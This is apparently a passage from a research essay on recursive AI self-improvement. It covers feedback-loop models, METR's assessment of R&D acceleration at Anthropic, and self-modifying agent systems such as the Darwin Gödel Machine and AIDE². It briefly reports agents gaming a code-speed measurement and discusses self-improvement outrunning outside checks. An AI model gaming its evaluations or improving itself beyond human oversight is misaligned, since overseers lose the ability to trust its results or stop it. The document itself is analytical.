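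Concentration also leaves fewer people who could notice a problem. Seven developers can try to reproduce one another's results and compare how their models behave, whereas a lone developer controls most of what outsiders see. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the published figures if anything depends on them, for example by starting the building clock late. An odd figure would be easier to notice beside six others. They also want several laboratories to pay evaluators through a common fund, to keep the evaluators independent, but a single developer would be the fund's only contributor and would still be paying its own evaluators.

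Relying on a single line of systems also risks shared errors. If the developer's check misses a flaw, every later system in that line may inherit it. Seven unrelated lines would be less likely to have the same flaw, and comparing them might expose it. Developing systems in many places doesn't guarantee this protection, because a thousand modified copies of one downloaded model can all carry the original flaw.

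Self-improvement that happens in one place is easier to control if someone outside the company can see the work and has the power to stop it. Otherwise, only the company can stop it. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop its work.

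## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Without strong feedback, AI progress can't keep accelerating by itself, however few developers there are and however short their cycles. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated from public figures that the feedback was still too weak for this. In November, METR reported after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both could easily be right, because feedback can double the pace of progress while still being far too weak to keep it accelerating.

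### The threshold

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. Researchers increase A at a rate Ȧ, which depends on how many researchers there are and on A itself, since earlier discoveries may supply better tools for later ones or may use up the easy ones.

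Let E be the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, which is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and outside inputs stay fixed. If E is constant, Ȧ is proportional to A^E. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A ∝ A^(E − 1).

If E is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If E is below 1, growth slows down. The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value.

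| Elasticity E | After a tenfold gain in efficiency | After a hundredfold gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.40 | Progress continues but keeps slowing |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 1.58 | 2.51 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

With an elasticity of 0.8, each tenfold gain takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before, and with 1.2 it takes about 0.63 times as long. Steady exponential growth needs an elasticity of exactly 1, which would be a coincidence, so a process with fixed inputs will normally either slow down or speed up.

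In farming and chipmaking the elasticity is well below 1. Studies of past progress in software put it below 1 as well, as long as they count only the effect of old ideas on new ones. AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. To get the strength of a route, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add the routes together:

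E = ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A),

where C is AI capability and ε(Y,X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1 per cent.

For example, suppose that the direct effect of old ideas on new ones is 0.5, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and that a 1 per cent increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The AI route contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9, and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that the last figure rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. The total can pass 1 without any sudden change, and it can fall back below 1 later if the research runs short of chips or data.

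### Three quantities to measure

The awkward term is ε(Ȧ,C), the effect of capability on discovery, because nobody has a good theory of how people, AI and chips combine in research. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by rolling all three into a single quantity, research effort (R), and assuming that discovery depends on total effort, whatever its source. The condition for acceleration becomes

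ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,R) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

Subtracting ε(Ȧ,A) from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) leaves a product of three factors:

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

The fraction in brackets is the return to research, and it includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has to grow by 20 per cent to keep efficiency growing by 10 per cent a year, the return is 0.5.

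The factor ε(R,C) measures how much a more capable AI helps research as a whole. This differs from how much faster a programmer works with it, because research also needs chips and work other than programming. The last factor, ε(C,A), measures how much capability the developer gets from better algorithms. The product of all three factors is the strength of the loop, and it has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

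### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only the narrow capabilities that help with AI research feed back into the loop, so they could accelerate while the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs lagged behind. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, broad capabilities accelerate only if

E + s > 1,

where s measures how the benefit that broad capabilities get from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if the benefit shrinks, perhaps because broad skills need data that is hard to collect.

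If E is 1.2 and s is −0.3, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency, algorithms improve 1.58 times as fast as at the start, but each further gain does only half as much for broad capabilities. Those capabilities therefore improve at 0.79 times their original rate. Someone who watched only the company's tests of AI research would see progress accelerate, even though the same models were improving more slowly at the work a hospital uses them for.

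Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. This matters for any measurement that relies on benchmarks, because they mostly consist of such work.

### The September calibration

To put numbers into the formula, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They set the return to research at 1 because a 2024 estimate found that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they judged that research effort was tripling too. They estimated the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, based on the relation between training computation and index scores. The loop then reaches the threshold if ε(R,C) is more than 1/6.5, or about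 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimated how much each point had raised engineers' productivity so far. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. The later model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers surveyed about another model, Mythos Preview, reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

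On these figures, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. The calculation leaves out the slower feedback through income. In the fuller version of the model, the strengths of the loops add up, so the income loops would have to contribute the remaining 0.4.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are weak. They think the fourfold gain, which comes from engineers judging their own productivity, is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate for engineers, it would overstate the gain to research as a whole, because labour is only part of what research uses. Correcting either problem would make the loop look weaker. The calculation also combines 16 points from one model with a fourfold gain from another.

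The return to research is even less certain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from threefold to tenfold a year. If it grows tenfold while research effort only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain per point drops from 15 per cent to 7, which is less than the observed 9 per cent. The return could just as easily be lower. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may have been growing much faster than assumed. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the required gain per point would be about 23 per cent.

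An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the value of a point changed. Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So the calibration is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for its answer, which covers only models available before the autumn.

### How large the shortfall might be

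Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The factor is about 1.7 on Cunningham and colleagues' own numbers.

If the 15 per cent threshold is right, Naam's range means that each point now adds between 1.5 and 3 per cent to research effort. Over 16 points, the total gain is about 27 to 60 per cent, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. A METR survey gives the lower estimate some support. Technical workers in the survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain to a whole research programme is smaller than that if it also depends on chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

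Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on opinions by using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher produces. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may not hold because AI models can write more code than necessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

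Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. One of his arguments, published on 27 September, was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Within six weeks, METR had reported an acceleration at Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included interviews with about fifteen people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

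METR's access was unusually deep. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents over time. Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because discoveries get harder to make and because progress had depended heavily on more chips. Most of the staff on the project came to accept the doubling after seeing the internal evidence, though they still disagreed among themselves.

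The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which it describes as roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released.

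The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier figures were too low, they could account for some of the speed-up.

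METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 per cent, and that other causes mattered a good deal when it began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and doesn't yet make the most important contributions by itself, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

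METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as limits on algorithms, data or chips for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a serious obstacle. But its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Even if there is no obstacle within those twelve months, one could still appear the following year.

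METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI concentrates on easily checked tasks and Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Because AECI focuses on easily checked tasks, the doubling is better evidence about narrow capabilities than about broad ones.

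Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The missing evidence includes the grounds for the 80 per cent guess and the analysis of obstacles, which bear most directly on how strong the loop is.

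### Anthropic's own figures

In an August report on the risks from its models, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by a factor of less than 2. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR publicly said the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

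The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but one of Anthropic's commitments depends on it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety rules, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was much help, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

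Staff give much larger estimates in informal polls on the company's Slack. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for the Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

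These figures would matter a great deal if they were accurate, because the calibration depends on how much research gains from each step in capability. If each point is worth 15 per cent, a doubling is worth five points. So if research needed only labour, the step from Mythos 5 to the newer model would have met the threshold with a gap of less than five points between their scores. If labour and chips for experiments count equally, doubling labour raises total effort by only about 41 per cent, and the gap would have to be under two and a half points.

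The share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out with only high-level supervision has risen to 26 per cent, but that can't by itself account for a doubling of research speed. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work without using any staff time, and people put the time they saved into the remaining work, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The rest of the speedup has to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what the staff told METR. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects from the same trend that Claude will lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027. But the share, which started near zero, can't pass 100 per cent, so it has to level off at some point, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

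Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied to METR on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as the safer choice. He also promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis of its pace and its position against the policy in the coming weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was then about to sell shares to the public. Investors may be impressed by rapid progress but worried if Anthropic crosses a safety threshold, so it's unclear whether its interests would bias its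 estimates up or down.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. She also argued that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Her reasoning runs like this:

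1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training computation. If computation grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, she uses two to three times.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
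3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that the gain in labour is now about tenfold.

This would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes. Cotra notes that it fits the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but METR gives those polls very little weight. The squaring also assumes that labour counts for half the work. If it counts for two-thirds, the four-to-nine range falls to about three to five. If extra labour can't replace experiments at all, a possibility Whitfill and Wu could not rule out, no amount of it would have doubled progress.

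She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument depends mostly on whether it does compound. In an invented case, progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next two years' worth takes twelve months, the one after takes six, then three, and the total never exceeds two years. If the pace instead stays doubled, ten years' worth of progress takes five years, but the pace today is the same in both cases.

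Cotra considers compounding a reasonable default, because better AI should speed up researchers further. METR also sees a significant risk of it. thezvi thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and points out that many researchers had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety and helped Cotra with her modelling, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These underestimates are a reason to take the faster forecasts seriously, but they are weak evidence about whether the pace will keep rising.

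### Why a doubled rate is not enough

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it happens with outside inputs held fixed, and Anthropic was still adding chips and staff. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the speed-up, but it did not observe what would happen if these additions stopped.

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a permanent doubling takes only half the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration does. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, and new chips and staff produce one unit of progress. The better AI that results produces another half a unit, which leads to a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches 2. In general, a loop of strength k multiplies the progress that comes from outside inputs by

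1 / (1 − k),

as long as k is below 1. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, progress is 1.8 times as fast because of AI, which corresponds to a k of about 0.44. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67, if AI caused all of it. The September calibration, which gave about 0.6, predates METR's findings and doesn't use any of the newer internal models, yet it implies a speed-up of about 2.4 times. The two results fit together rather well.

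If the feedback loop has a strength r below 1, AI eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r). This formula applies only once the loop has had its full effect, and one year may be too short for that. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't show that the loop is weaker than 1, because a stronger loop also passes through a doubling as progress accelerates. Even below 1, the speedup can be large. At a strength of 0.8, progress is five times as fast as it would be without AI, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast. A modest further improvement in how useful AI is to research could therefore greatly speed up progress without the loop sustaining itself.

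A growth rate can rise without any feedback. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up more of the revenue. An index of AI progress could speed up in the same way if a quickly improving skill came to count for more of the score.

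A more conclusive test would measure how much a better model increases research output when nothing else changes. A company could give similar teams the same chips and the same problems, with an older model for some teams and a newer one for the others. If the newer model scored three points higher, its teams would need to do over 52 per cent more research to meet the September threshold. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial of this kind. It would have to last months and include choosing what to work on, since a one-day trial would mostly measure coding. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising.

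Estimating the threshold also requires better data, especially on the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of research spending that goes to staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues think companies could publish such figures without revealing much. METR has already seen Anthropic's records of efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, so a much better estimate of the loop's strength may require only Anthropic's permission to publish it, with no new experiments.

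## Whether concentration makes improvement faster

A feedback loop could run inside one program, one company or a whole industry. Yudkowsky expected a loop inside one program to be the fastest, because a system that edits itself doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Researchers have since built several programs that edit themselves, though all are far more modest than a seed AI.

### An agent that edits its own code

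Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues named their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, so newer systems test changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, a language model in a harness. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, outlines the same loop:

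1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, taking into account how well each one scores and how many descendants it already has.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent.

Only the harness changed, while the model's weights, the tests and the rule for picking parents stayed the same. For example, the agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and began writing several solutions and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and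 cost about $22,000.

Scores on the tasks that guide a search can overstate how much a system has improved. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later system in the same family, went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the tasks it evolved on, but gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used. *Dalek* also cites evidence that evolving a harness doesn't consistently beat giving an unmodified agent the same extra computation.

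Getting better at programming need not make an agent better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues assumed that it would, because editing an agent is a programming job, and they found that the system did worse when they froze the agent that does the editing. That is decent evidence that letting the improver change was useful over a whole run, but it doesn't separate the improver's skill from how easy the agents were to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second, because the second is easier to improve. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled.

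### Better at the task or better at improving

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan et al., 2026) distinguishes structural from effective recursion. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains these terms, recursion is structural when a system changes the mechanism that governs its later revisions, and its successors inherit and reuse that change. It is effective when an independent assessment also shows that the successors are better on comparable budgets. A system that keeps rewriting its own editing routine without getting better at editing is only structurally recursive.

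The cleanest way to test whether a new improver is better than an old one is to have each work on a copy of the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for this test in papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four made this one on a matched budget. The search missed work that uses other terms, so it is only a guide to the research literature.

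AlphaEvolve (2025) isn't structurally recursive. People designed its search procedure, which keeps a population of programs, varies them and retains those that score best on a fixed test. It cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent, which could eventually help a successor that runs on a better model, but that feedback loop involves the whole of Google. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is simpler. An agent repeatedly edits the same piece of work and keeps each edit that improves a validation score, but the agent itself doesn't change.

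The most thorough of the later experiments is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Srikanth and colleagues had one agent rewrite the code of a second agent, which carried out AI research tasks such as training a model or improving a harness. Each rewritten agent had the same dollar budget, and a rewrite was kept only if the new agent's solutions scored better on hidden data. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

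The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if 99 proposals were all worthless, about four would still set a new record through noise in the scores. Two further runs of AIDE² kept two and four rewrites. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was not among the subjects of the tasks that guided the search. On tasks that reward faster code for graphics chips, the share of cases in which the agent gamed the measurement also fell from 55 to 32 per cent.

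This process was not fully recursive, though, because the engineers' agent proposed the rewrites and never changed during the run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which an agent discovered midway through the run proposed the rewrites instead. Three runs with the discovered agent ended at an average of 0.780, and three with the engineers' agent ended at an average of 0.782. The discovered agent seemed to get there in about half the steps, but three runs are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

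*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for MetaRSI, a system built to change its training data, harness and weights, and to revise the procedure that chooses those changes. In a proper swap test, the revised improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original added 4.9. This is effective recursion across one revision. A second and third revision would have to bring similar gains to show compounding, and an older system, STOP, gives some reason for caution. STOP is a program that improves programs, and its self-rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5.

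| System | What changes | What proposes the changes | Did the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | The agent that is changing | Plausibly; no swap test |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs | A search procedure that people designed | No |
| Autoresearch | One piece of work | An agent that stays the same | No |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | A separate agent that people built | Inconclusive |
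| MetaRSI | Data, harness and weights | An improver that the system revises | Yes, across one revision |

### What a company gains by keeping the work together

None of these experiments compares one concentrated effort with several separate ones that have the same total resources, so the case for concentration has to rest on reasoning about how companies do research.

Better training methods are worth more to whoever has more chips. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage, evidently from Anthropic, on what the company calls compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power train a model that used to need 100, and 100 units train one that would have needed 400. On a run that would have needed 10,000 units, the same discovery saves 7,500. Multipliers also combine by multiplication, so a company with two fourfold ones gets 1,600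 units' worth of training from 100, and a rival with neither needs sixteen times as many chips to match it. Anthropic describes this advantage as hard to replicate. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the claim as long as the methods stay secret.

A company can also use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic's staff were working with unreleased models while METR was there. The same models help prepare training tasks and data, so a lead in one model can improve the training material for the next.

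Concentration can also save the time that ideas take to travel between companies. Suppose that ten improvements each take 30 days to find and each depends on the one before. A company that makes all ten needs 300 days. If a different company makes each one, and the next has to wait 60 days for a published paper, the nine waits add 540 days, for a total of 840. The example is deliberately extreme, since many improvements don't depend on one another and a rival may find the missing step by itself. But publication delays matter more as research speeds up. If AI shortens the research to three days per step, the single company finishes in 30 days, while the others, still waiting 60 days between steps, need 570.

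Sunehag adds a more general reason, which is that some of a group's work goes into organising the group. A group can therefore outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources. AI projects can avoid part of this extra work by having one agent, directed by people, remember the state of the project and assign jobs. However, his comparison assumes equal resources. An industry usually has more chips and people than any one company in it, so it can tolerate some waste.

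### What concentration costs

Concentration can let the same number of agents test more ideas by avoiding duplicated work. Suppose there are 1,000 untested ideas and 1,000 agents, each able to test one idea. A single company with all the agents could test every idea. If ten companies had 100 agents each, and each company picked 100 ideas at random without consulting the others, they would test only about 651 different ideas because some companies would pick the same ones.

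Now suppose that the single company's agents are copies of one model, and that 400 of the ideas would never occur to that model. The company can then test at most 600. If the ten companies use different models with unrelated blind spots, they still cover about 651, so the single company loses its advantage. Coordination prevents duplicated effort, but it can't supply ideas that none of the agents would have had. The ten companies do need to share their results, because otherwise each benefits from only its own 100 tests. Burtsev's simulation, in which an open network overtook closed laboratories, depended on this kind of sharing.

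A single developer can deliberately preserve variety, and the self-modifying systems suggest that doing so helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak agents in its archive because their descendants may perform well. The first agent in AIDE² always built on its best solution so far, and on one task nearly all its solutions descended from a single draft. The final agent maintained solutions in five styles, from conservative to aggressive, and regularly tried its best solution in another style. So self-improvement concentrated in one place produced an agent that spreads its effort over several approaches. The styles were only different instructions to the same model, though, and they probably vary less than the habits of unrelated models would.

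Improvements may be hard to keep secret. Some are difficult to find but easy to check, such as a faster way to multiply matrices. A rival who hears about one can quickly confirm that it works, and an employee who changes jobs can remember it. If AI mostly finds improvements of this sort, progress should spread. Some evidence suggests that AI does mostly find them. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops and found that 53 worked on problems where the check was a program, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result.

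Sunehag gives an example of how quickly others can build on a checkable result. The day after OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, another paper used a language model to inspect the machine-readable version and prove a further result. But OpenAI had published that proof, and a company that wants to keep a method secret won't publish it. Much of the sharing in AI so far may have happened more because researchers wanted credit than because secrets are hard to keep.

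Some discoveries are also much easier to check than others. A rival can test faster code on one machine, but it may have to train a large model to learn whether a new training recipe works for the largest models. For that it would need to know the recipe in detail and have enough spare chips. The argument from leakage therefore applies well to discoveries like AlphaEvolve's but rather poorly to the compute multipliers that Anthropic describes, which may matter most.

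### How closely rivals follow

If ideas stayed inside the leading companies, models that anyone can download should fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open models lagged the leading ones by about four months, a short gap for groups with fewer chips and no access to the leaders' methods. That gap is about seventeen times the seven-day lead that Yudkowsky thought could become impossible to close, yet the open models have not been left behind. He was describing a world with much stronger feedback than today's, so the comparison is evidence against a decisive lead now but provides little evidence about whether one could emerge later.

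A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in progress between them grows. If the leader's models improve at twice their former pace, as METR found at Anthropic, four months contain what used to be eight months of progress. A follower who stays four months behind must then be speeding up too, which would suggest that the cause of the acceleration is not confined to one company. Followers may also keep up by imitating released models. That would show that results spread, but not that followers could do the research themselves if the leader stopped releasing anything.

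Public models are a poor guide to the models companies use internally. Suppose a company uses a new model for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The open model arrives seven months after the company's researchers had the same capability, and by then they probably have something better. Comparing public models also misses methods that make research cheaper but don't affect benchmark scores. A company could therefore be widening its lead for some time before its released models showed it.

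### One locus or many

Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at once under human direction. They appear to belong to a single locus, since the company decides which of their changes go into the next Claude model. If the agents can also keep, without asking anyone, notes or tools that affect their later work, then each agent is also a small locus, with much less at stake.

Several developers train leading models separately, and other groups modify the open ones. Their work also feeds back into the leading developers' systems. Sunehag cites GitHub's figure of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers and AI agents made these commits together, and selected public code becomes training data for general-purpose models. A company's models therefore improve partly through the work of millions of people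 outside the company.

AI improvement today happens in many places of very unequal size, and a handful of companies decide on the changes to the most capable models. This concentration seems to make each company faster than it would be if its researchers worked apart. Nobody has tested whether one company with all the chips would outpace the present handful. It would lose less to duplicated work and slow publication, but it would also have fewer ideas from people who think differently. Programs that modify themselves offer little evidence either way, because their measured gains are mostly in doing tasks, and the best evidence that such a program became better at making improvements covers a single revision.

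## What a check on a modified system can establish

The self-modifying programs built so far keep a change when it raises a test score. A score can rise without a real improvement, so theorists have long wondered whether a stronger check is possible. Their results matter to the runaway claim, which depends on an AI continuing to find real improvements after outsiders can no longer check it.

### Changes that come with a proof

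The strictest check is a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, provided that it first proves the rewrite useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, which need not be a good one, and a routine that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its surroundings, the cost of each computation and the rewards it should maximise. It then works as follows:

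1. The search routine produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof.
2. It looks for a proof of one particular theorem, that making this rewrite now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the program alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the search routine too.

The theorem in step 2 is demanding because the value of leaving the program alone includes any better rewrite it might find later by continuing to search. If a small speed-up now would rule out a much larger one next week, the theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

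Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Writing axioms for a processor is fairly easy, but a proof that a new version will serve hospitals better needs axioms about hospitals. The axioms can be probabilistic, but someone still has to describe what the world might be like, and a proof based on a wrong description doesn't guarantee an improvement. Finding proofs is also hard, because the time a brute-force search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's routine does better by testing short programs that generate proofs, but its guarantee of efficiency ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. With a modern neural network, the machine would have to prove theorems about billions of weights.

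Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely try a change without a proof, see that it works and keep it. Nearly all progress in language models has happened this way.

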